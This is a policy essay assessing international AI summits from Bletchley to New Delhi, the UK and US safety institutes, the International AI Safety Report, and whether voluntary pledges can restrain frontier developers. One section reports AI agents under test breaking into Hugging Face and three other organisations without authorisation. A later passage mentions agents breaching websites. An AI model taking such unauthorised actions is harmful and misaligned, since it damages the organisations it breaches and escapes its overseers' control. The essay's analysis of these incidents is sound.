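A company that warns of catastrophe implies that its product is extraordinarily powerful, which can help sales. Frightened ministers then need expert advice, and a handful of companies hold much of the expertise. If the resulting rules cover only rare future events, they do not affect how those companies treat workers, collect data and dominate markets. Deshmukh and colleagues add that voluntary pledges like those made in Seoul can create "the illusion of progress" while business continues as before. They also say that such pledges barely address labour, competition or children's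 safety.

A warning can be true even if someone profits from it, and independent scientists such as Bengio and Russell give the same warning. The accusation is more useful as a claim that companies would have less influence over the summits without the fear of catastrophe. The New Delhi summit roughly tested this claim, because the hosts took catastrophe off the agenda.

### The summit in New Delhi

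The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 under the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The Indian government organised it around three themes, which it called sutras: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or chakras, covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

Anyone could attend, at least on the first days, whereas Bletchley and Paris had been by invitation. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 and Brookings at 300,000. Neither explains how the organisers counted, and the higher figure may count people more than once if they came on several days. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and 22 heads of state or government and over 300 exhibitors took part. China sent a small delegation led by a vice-minister of science during its new year holiday.

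The event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), a report for *TIME*. The organisers expelled an Indian university from the exhibition for passing off a Chinese robot dog as its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei spoke in a hall that was more than half empty, because officials had restricted entry at short notice. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) describes how the authorities evicted homeless people from a road leading to the venue before the summit.

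India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. The conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance's pledge covers seven years and Adani's runs to 2035, which is a reason for some caution about Vaishnaw's two-year total.

The working groups produced several things that fit the development argument. The most practical is the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of case studies meant to help countries copy what has worked elsewhere. Singh and colleagues cite Adalat AI, an Indian system for courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries that share India's common law tradition. They think the collection will deteriorate unless somebody pays to maintain it, and that it should include failures. Another product is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion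 of AI, a voluntary text on wider access to AI resources. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, even though such access was central to India's case.

### The declaration and the missing word "safety"

The New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes with a list of endorsers, has a section for each working group. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" is closest to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. In it, the endorsers say that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

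This commits nobody to anything, and "security" could mean protecting AI systems from hackers, protecting countries from AI, or both. Industry is the only party named as leading any of the measures, and those measures are described as voluntary. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Singh and colleagues report that the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing and evaluating AI systems. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons" with a very similar description, so the idea appears to have been kept under a name that omits "safety".

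On 21 February Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). This is why some sources give 86 and others 88. The official list has 92 names, including two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Singh and colleagues count these two twice when they refer to 92 countries plus both organisations.

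The 90 states that signed include the United States, China, Britain and the rest of the G7. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel. Nigeria and South Africa did not, which fits poorly with the text's presentation as the voice of the developing world, though their absence may have many causes.

Brookings interprets the American signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation on AI even while it rejects global governance. A simpler explanation is that the American delegation had come to New Delhi to sell chips, cloud services and models to countries that wanted AI of their own, and a declaration in favour of wide adoption suited that purpose. Under either explanation, the signature is little evidence of what the United States would accept on severe risk, because the declaration required no commitments from it.

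### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced a set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and her co-authors count 13 signatories. *India's AI Trajectory*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) describes two promises the companies made. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to work with governments and local partners on data and tests for languages and cultures that developers have neglected, though the companies remain free to choose their own tools and methods.

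Neither promise concerns severe risk, though the second could help with it indirectly, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Odia. The companies presented that promise as a matter of access and performance. Both promises are sensible and probably cheap. In 2025 Anthropic was already publishing reports on how its models were used. If usage data eventually shows which workers are losing out, the first promise will be worth more to people who care about present harm than anything in the declaration.

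Russell, who wants binding rules on the most dangerous systems, told Fortune that "any commitments at all" were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to legally binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased. He said that people had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The outcome therefore left out both harms that children suffer now and harms that may never happen.

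### Critics who got their wish and were still unhappy

Many critics of Bletchley disliked what followed, though they should have liked it if catastrophe had been crowding out everything else. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, direct AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they were glad that the environmental damage from AI had become a subject of international politics and that some money had gone to public interest AI. But they thought the hosts had embraced ever larger models and lighter regulation, and they refused to join a new coalition for sustainable AI because it placed no binding obligations on its members.

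Human rights groups liked the New Delhi summit even less. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. She said world leaders had praised India's technological progress while ignoring its use of facial recognition and automated welfare systems. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that a coalition of digital rights groups complained that the organisers had not taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight.

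In their Brookings commentary *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) focus on who took part in the New Delhi summit. It was open to the public, but civil society groups were absent from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the chief executives of the big technology companies attended. The only all-women panel got the last slot on the last day, in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo also describe New Delhi as continuing the move at Paris "away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national champions. They consider this a loss, and observe that the AI ethics and AI safety communities now both meet at side events because neither has much of a place in the official programme.

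Their account also weakens the idea that companies depend on fear for their influence. With catastrophe off the agenda, the companies signed deals and were photographed with the prime minister. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, concluded that the summit's leading outcome favoured the agendas and businesses of the largest technology companies. Altman warned of early superintelligence within a couple of years in the same week that his company announced a data centre deal. Fear may still help such companies, but in New Delhi they did very well from a promise of growth. Leaving catastrophe off the agenda has not ended corporate influence, though putting it back would not by itself do so either.

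### How speculative the danger is

When MacCarthy called loss of control "far-fetched" in February 2025, the evidence for it came mainly from theory and artificial experiments. In July 2026 nearly 700 OpenAI agents under test coordinated an unauthorised break-in to the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

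These intrusions fell far short of catastrophe, and they do not show that AI could wipe out humanity. But they combined hacking, a danger MacCarthy took seriously, with AI acting outside human direction, which he dismissed. His confidence that governments could safely set the second danger aside now looks mistaken. The case for attending to present harm holds up better because it does not depend on severe risks being imaginary. A minister can take both present harm and severe risks seriously and still think it is more urgent to help a person who has wrongly lost a food ration.

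### What present harms gained

Development and access gained the most from the New Delhi summit. Poorer countries got a summit on their own priorities, a collection of practical examples and a promise of better testing in their languages. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that she liked the emphasis on happiness and welfare, and that no credible Western summit would have chosen such a slogan. These are real gains for advocates of inclusion, though most still exist mainly on paper.

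Discrimination, surveillance and privacy gained almost nothing. The declaration mentions none of them, nor human rights, although the Bletchley signatories had at least listed bias, privacy and human rights among their concerns. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the programme and found that the talk of "democratising" AI had not led to more space for rights, privacy or non-discrimination (cited in Sinha, 2026, *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*).

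Employment received more attention, but most of it went to training. The signatories took note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a guide to workforce development. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses.

The summit may have done the environment more harm than good. The signatories endorsed energy-efficient AI and recognised voluntary principles for it, while companies announced enormous data centres. Singh and colleagues give an estimate that data centres' water use in India will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion by 2030. Most of the country's existing centres are in its most water-stressed cities, and developers can build new ones without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment.

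So the focus on catastrophe does not seem to be what kept these harms off the agenda. A host that wants investment has little reason to dwell on how AI affects workers or rivers, and a government that uses facial recognition on its own citizens is unlikely to hold a summit about surveillance. Both would be true even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. A defender of the original complaint could answer that two summits are a small sample, and that the damage in 2023 was to national budgets and laws, which would not appear in a summit programme.

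The Bletchley summit may even have helped draw attention to existing harms. Deshmukh and colleagues, who do not favour its agenda, observe that it provoked a heated debate about shifting attention to those harms. The unions and rights groups that wrote to Sunak had a clear target and a large audience, and the American vice-president made much the same case in London that week.

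## The view that summits are a useful place for safety commitments

Defenders of the summits argue that even when the promises made there are weak, the meetings can lead to tests, institutions and shared methods that would otherwise have come later or not at all. They also argue that governments rarely start with binding rules for a new technology. They expect less of the summits than critics do, and few claim that a declaration restrains anyone by itself.

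### Promises without legal force

The best-known general argument for this view comes from Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. They call an international agreement hard when its obligations are precise and legally binding and a third party, such as a court, has authority to apply them. An agreement becomes softer as it loses any of these qualities. The Bletchley Declaration is soft in every respect. The Seoul commitments are a little harder because companies promised a particular kind of document by a particular date, but no outside body could rule on whether a document was good enough.

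Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft agreements, which are easier to reach, infringe less on sovereignty, and help parties with different interests compromise. Soft agreements also help governments deal with uncertainty, which matters a great deal for AI. In 2023 nobody knew which capabilities would prove dangerous or how to measure them. A treaty written then might have committed governments to the wrong definitions, whereas governments can revise a declaration at the next meeting.

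Governments can also weaken a safety commitment at the next summit, as safety researchers complain that they did in Paris. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law can work against each other, whereas most earlier work treated them as alternatives or complements. For example, a government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a vague agreement on the same subject and present it as the international consensus. The New Delhi Declaration, which repeatedly uses the word "voluntary", would suit that purpose well.

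### How a summit could lower risk

Officials and companies tend to put off work that has no deadline, and a summit gives them one. CSIS notes that the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out a week before the Paris summit. Several companies also published their safety frameworks shortly before it. But governments missed the same deadline for their own work on risk thresholds and faced no obvious consequences. The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. With AI developing this quickly, a promise due at the next summit may concern models that are no longer in use by then.

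A public promise gives outsiders something to check. For example, the Soviet Union and its allies accepted language on human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding agreement. Dissidents there then formed groups to monitor whether their governments complied. Researchers can similarly compare a company's safety framework with what it promised in Seoul, but only if the promise was specific. Wildeford wrote in 2025 that most companies still needed to say clearly when a model would be dangerous enough to require safeguards, how they would detect this, and what they would do then.

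Summits can also spread terms that legislators later adopt. Central bankers agreed on the first Basel accord on bank capital in 1988 without any power to make law, and more than 100 countries eventually based their own rules on it. Similarly, on a small scale, the Seoul texts gave governments and companies common terms for severe risks, thresholds and safety frameworks. California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish such frameworks, though this does not show that legislators got the idea from Seoul.

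Rivals can meet at a summit without agreeing on much. Ritchie and colleagues describe the Bletchley text as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Britain secured both signatures although it had less influence over the AI industry than the United States and less economic weight than China. China also announced its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes around the time of the Paris summit. Such contact could help in a crisis, when officials need to know whom to call. But the benefit is hard to observe, and there is no public evidence that either country has changed how it treats a frontier model because of a conversation at a summit.

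The last mechanism, the creation of lasting institutions, is the easiest to check.

### The British and American institutes

Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI several months before Bletchley and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Harris gave a speech in London the same week announcing an American institute. Both governments were already moving towards testing models, so the summit probably affected the timing and form of the institutes more than the decision to create them.

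Britain's AI Security Institute is the defenders' strongest example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. They add that it has attracted top technical staff at lower pay than companies offer, and that safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools. The institute also publishes research that companies have less reason to do. In one study, it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

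Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. They said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as AI helping people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name upset people who wanted governments to use the word "safety", but the narrower mandate is close to what most worried the Bletchley signatories. The government has also kept funding the institute, and in October 2026 it planned to provide another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

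A test from late 2026 shows how a government benefits from having its own experts. The institute had built a cyber test it expected to use for several months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The institute shared the result with the prime minister before he said publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. OpenAI points out that the institute tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

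By the time the institute published its findings, OpenAI had been selling the model for two weeks. The institute could warn the government, but it had no power to delay the release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it also cannot compel companies to hand over models for testing and depends on their goodwill. That dependence would be awkward if ministers decided to regulate those companies, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. She also credits it with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China.

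The American institute has done worse. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, said the new center would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it almost the same mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI".

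The US centre's main problems are money, leadership and independence. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

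The centre still publishes some research, although the story also says that it has stopped. In April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST has announced guidance from the centre, under its newest name, on handling incidents during training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that the centre developed with Scale AI. Its 600 questions measure how much a model helps with chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale ran the test on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose. But the centre's public reporting on how safely particular systems perform has disappeared, and Congress began asking why in August.

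The two institutes began in the same week with much the same purpose. Three years later, one has permanent leadership and about eight times the other's budget. National politics caused this difference, and no summit text required either government to keep its institute strong.

### The network of institutes

The summits can more plausibly be credited with the international network that connects these bodies. Australia's Department of Industry traces the network's work to the statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024, and members launched the network that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul. China and India have bodies of their own but are not members.

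In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and says that trust in AI is vital to its adoption. The British institute, the American institute and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names within a year. But the United States stayed in the network, which it might not have done under the old name.

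A tester who writes poor prompts, or gives a model too few tools or attempts, can conclude that the model is harmless when a determined user could get much more out of it. Two institutes can therefore test the same model and disagree. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agreed that testers should decide beforehand whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. They also agreed that testers should report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or how much to publish when details could help an attacker.

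The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members completed their first joint guidance when they met in Seoul in 2026, and made AI agents a priority for the next round. The network now meets mostly alongside research conferences, so it could continue without the summits. Defenders of the summits hope for lasting results like this. Governments cannot set common risk thresholds until they can measure capabilities in the same way, and the network is working on that. But its guidance explains only how to run a test, not what anyone must do if a model fails it.

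Some of the newer members and their counterparts may also exist mostly in name. Wildeford warned in 2025 that the French and Indian institutes were mainly joint programmes between existing organisations, with no new resources, and that China's was a consortium of eight institutions. A government can announce such a body at a summit without hiring anyone who can test a model.

### The International AI Safety Report

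The summits contributed most clearly to the International AI Safety Report, because the British government commissioned it at Bletchley. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The United States and China both supported the first full edition, but the United States withheld its support from the second, as Bengio confirmed when it was published.

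The report resembles the assessments that climate scientists write for governments. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and leaves policy recommendations to others. A minister from a country with few AI experts can use it without relying on AI companies for information, which partly answers the complaint that fear of AI makes governments dependent on those companies.

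The International AI Safety Report has not made governments act, as its reception in Paris showed. Still, it has continued under hosts with little interest in its subject, and it gives people arguing about catastrophic risk a common body of evidence. The loss of American support matters more for the report's political standing than for its science. A government that has endorsed a report finds it harder to dismiss the contents later, so the United States, which has the most frontier developers, can now more easily dismiss this one.

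### The Nuclear Security Summits

The best precedent is the four nuclear security summits, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. President Obama started them to stop terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. Leaders of about 50 countries attended, and the summits, like those on AI, produced communiqués without legal force.

The most useful innovation of the Nuclear Security Summits was to let each country bring its own pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift". A government might promise to give up its highly enriched uranium, convert a research reactor to safer fuel or ratify a treaty, and its leader would meet the same group of leaders again two years later. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". In 2014, for example, 35 countries promised to build international guidance on nuclear security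 into their national rules. Countries could make these pledges without waiting for the most reluctant government, whereas the need for everyone's agreement has weakened the AI declarations.

The nuclear security summits led countries to give up or secure weapons-usable material. Ukraine promised in 2010 to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left the country days before that summit opened. In 2014 Japan promised to remove hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable material from a research facility, and it did so in time for the 2016 summit. At that summit, the last in the series, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons. The White House counted about 260 national pledges from the first three summits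 and said that countries had fulfilled nearly three quarters of them.

The summits do not deserve all the credit. The United States had been running programmes to retrieve such material for years, and it often paid for the work. The summits also dealt mostly with civilian material and largely left out military stocks, which make up most of the world's total. Russia boycotted the final meeting. But the timing of the Ukrainian and Japanese removals suggests that the prospect of facing other leaders sped them up.

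AI lacks several of the conditions that made this possible. Relatively few states held weapons-usable material, and the number could fall as they gave it up. Few companies build frontier models, but similar abilities soon spread beyond them, as the British findings on open-weight models show. Once people have downloaded a model, it can't be collected and shipped away as weapons-usable material can.

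Inspectors can also weigh uranium, seal it and confirm that it has left a building. A company can easily copy an AI model, so deleting one copy is little proof that the model is gone, and the institutes are still working out how to measure what a model can do. Advanced AI chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects that few factories can make, but no AI summit has produced national pledges to account for them.

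Governments also owned or closely controlled the nuclear material they gave up, so a president who promised to remove it could usually order officials to do so. Frontier models belong to private companies that make money from them, and some governments at the AI summits have none within their borders. Many countries also gave up old reactor fuel that they hardly needed, whereas an AI company would give up its most valuable product.

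Individual pledges could still work despite these differences. A government could promise to give its institute legal access to models, fund a set number of testers or require companies to report serious incidents, and then account for its progress at the next summit. Each of these steps is within a government's control and easy to check. The AI summits have mostly asked governments to endorse a common text instead.

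### What compliance scores measure

Defenders of summits often point out that governments keep more of their informal promises than cynics expect. Much of the evidence comes from two research groups at the University of Toronto that have long tracked promises from the G7 and G20 summits. They select a sample of commitments from each summit, often about 20 out of several hundred, and look at what every member does before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply. The groups average these scores and convert them to percentages. The long-run averages are roughly 77% for the G7 and 71% for the G20.

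These percentages are easy to misread. On this scale, a country that only partly keeps a promise scores 50%, and a group scores 75% if half its members comply fully and the other half partly. The result also depends heavily on what researchers count. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels compared measurable economic promises from the summits of 1975 to 1989 with the outcomes, and found that leaders had achieved only about a third of what they had promised.

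Even a perfect compliance score would not show that a summit caused anything. Officials who draft a communiqué know what their governments are already planning, and the safest promises are to do things those governments would have done anyway. If a country announces a budget increase in March, promises it at a summit in June and spends the money in September, the researchers record compliance even though the summit changed nothing. A very high score may mean that the promises were too easy. The same problem affects any count of how many AI companies published the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

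To tell whether a summit promise had an effect, a researcher would need to know what each government or company had already planned, or compare them with similar ones that made no promise. Timing can also help, as it does with Ukraine's uranium. Of the AI summits' products, the network of institutes comes closest to showing such an effect, since governments stated their intention in Seoul and launched it six months later. The British institute is harder to attribute to a summit because the taskforce already existed.

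## The view that summits cannot bind those who matter

Someone can credit the summits with the network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report and still doubt that any summit could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. People who hold this view blame the way summits work, and would expect much the same result even if every host cared about safety as much as Britain did in 2023.

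### Why a careful host is not enough

A host who wants many signatures still has to accept vague wording, while a firmer agreement among a smaller group doesn't commit the governments outside it. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, told Perrigo that full consensus on how to govern AI was "a far cry from reality". She thought the main problem was giving competing countries and companies a reason to negotiate at all.

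Each host can also change the agenda. The staff who run an AI summit work for the host government and have no mandate once the next host takes over. When France showed little interest in the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, no official had the job of reminding governments about them. A permanent secretariat, whose staff keep records and follow up on overdue promises, could have done so. The countries that joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty have both a secretariat and a governing body, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, and in 2012 they added a protocol on the illicit tobacco trade.

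Nobody has the authority to verify what companies and governments report about themselves, either, and even Britain's institute depends on the companies' goodwill.

Finally, the leading state can refuse to take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The rest of the world has little to threaten or offer. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that because so few countries build frontier AI, "there isn't any forcing function to coordinate any global conversation".

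This view is somewhat exaggerated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and American AI companies want European customers. But governments would have to use this leverage against the United States, which many of them rely on for defence.

### The American position since Paris

After refusing to sign the Paris statement, the Trump administration turned its objection into a general policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'", and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance (quoted in Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

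That September, an American representative told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI governance. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he thought endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

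Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the same message in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in a speech published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected it was mostly cosmetic. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He told other governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

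On Kratsios's view, few summits could be useful, because he can call the result symbolic if the participants promise nothing and a loss of sovereignty if they accept a binding rule.

Other officials have sounded more flexible. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But according to Nextgov, he also said that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

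By the autumn the language was harsher. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He saw no reason to pause development. He also said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*).

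Trump repeated the point on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In talks with Trump there, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

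The administration has accepted some kinds of cooperation. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, agreed with China to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and in June 2026 joined 34 other countries in a statement on AI and growth, which Tanner and colleagues describe. None of these gives an outside body authority over American companies. This evidence suggests that the administration will talk, share practices and sign voluntary texts, but will not accept an international regulator.

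Kratsios has a reasonable democratic argument. Americans can vote out the people who write their laws, but not those who run an international agency. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* answers that national sovereignty would not protect the United States from a self-replicating cyberweapon or from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help. This is a strong reply to the claim that each country can look after itself.

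Strict American law could still achieve a great deal, because so much frontier development takes place in the United States. But in his executive order of June 2026, Trump only asks companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

### Two developers and a threshold

An example from game theory shows why some people think voluntary pledges must fail and others think they could work. Suppose two developers have promised not to release models above a risk threshold until they have adequate safeguards. Each can keep the promise or break it. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to one developer, and the other faces the same choice.

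| The developer's choice | First case, if the other holds | First case, if the other releases | Second case, if the other holds | Second case, if the other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, releasing is always the better choice for each developer. Releasing is worth 4 and holding 3 if the other developer holds, and releasing is worth 2 and holding 1 if the other releases. So both release and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding. A joint announcement at a summit does not help, because even a developer that believes the other's promise gains by breaking its own.

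A penalty can change this. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a breach and *c* the penalty for a developer that is caught. Releasing alone is then worth 4 − *pc* on average and holding is worth 3, so the developer keeps its pledge only if *pc* is greater than 1. The condition is the same when the other developer releases, because holding is then worth 1 and releasing is worth 2 − *pc*.

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 5 to deter the developer, which exceeds the value of any outcome in the table. With a 90% chance, a penalty of slightly more than 1.1 is enough. Better inspection therefore allows a much smaller penalty. If the only penalty is bad publicity worth 0.5, the developer will break its promise even when detection is certain.

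The example also shows why one absentee matters so much. A developer that accepts an enforced pledge while its competitor stays out and releases gets 1, less than the 2 it would get if neither joined and both released. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the other, even though each would get 3 if both joined.

Repeated dealings can sometimes replace a formal penalty. Suppose two developers face the same choice with every new model, and both will release in every later round if either cheats. A developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. Holding back is worthwhile as long as each developer values any round at least half as much as the one before it. But this works only if breaches are detected, and it fails if a single early release can decide the whole contest.

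In the second case, holding is worth 4 if both do it, and releasing alone is worth only 3, so neither developer wants to break the agreement if the other keeps it. Each still wants to release if it expects the other to, because holding alone is worth 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Each developer needs to be confident that the other will hold.

A developer does better by holding only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold. At 40%, holding is worth 2.2 on average and releasing 2.4, so it releases. At 60%, holding is worth 2.8 and releasing 2.6, so it holds. A summit that brought the chief executives together and raised each one's estimate from 40% to 60% would lead them both to hold, without any inspectors or fines.

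More developers make this harder. If a developer has five competitors and a release by any one of them would spoil the agreement, it needs to be about 87% confident that each will hold back, assuming they decide independently. A summit pledge that leaves out one serious competitor may therefore achieve little even in the second case.

### Which case describes AI development

People disagree about summits partly because they disagree about these numbers. Those who see AI as a race that one side can win think developers are in the first case, while those who think a reckless release would also hurt whoever made it have reason to believe developers are in the second.

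Trump describes something like the first case, or worse. According to MeriTalk, he told the General Assembly that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". A leader who expects to win may prefer a race to joint restraint. If a race were worth 3.5 to the United States and joint restraint only 3, the American government would turn down even a perfectly enforced agreement. Nonzero also warns that as the finish line approaches, the country in second place has a strong incentive to sabotage the country in first.

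Some executives sound closer to the second case. On 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and called for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier developers. Roytburg reports that Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, but that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race in both cases, so a company in the first case would also want everyone to slow down. The cases differ only in what the company would do once its competitors had slowed down. Pledges to pause only if competitors do also don't show which case applies, because pausing alone is the worst outcome for a company in both.

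The answer may depend on the kind of danger. If a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, people all over the world suffer, but the company that released the model has already earned money from it. That resembles the first case, unless courts or regulators make the company pay. An AI system that escapes control may harm its own developer first, which makes restraint more attractive. Daily Sabah notes that OpenAI's agents have broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. Such incidents give a company selfish reasons to be careful, but one that expects only embarrassment may still think the risk is worth taking.

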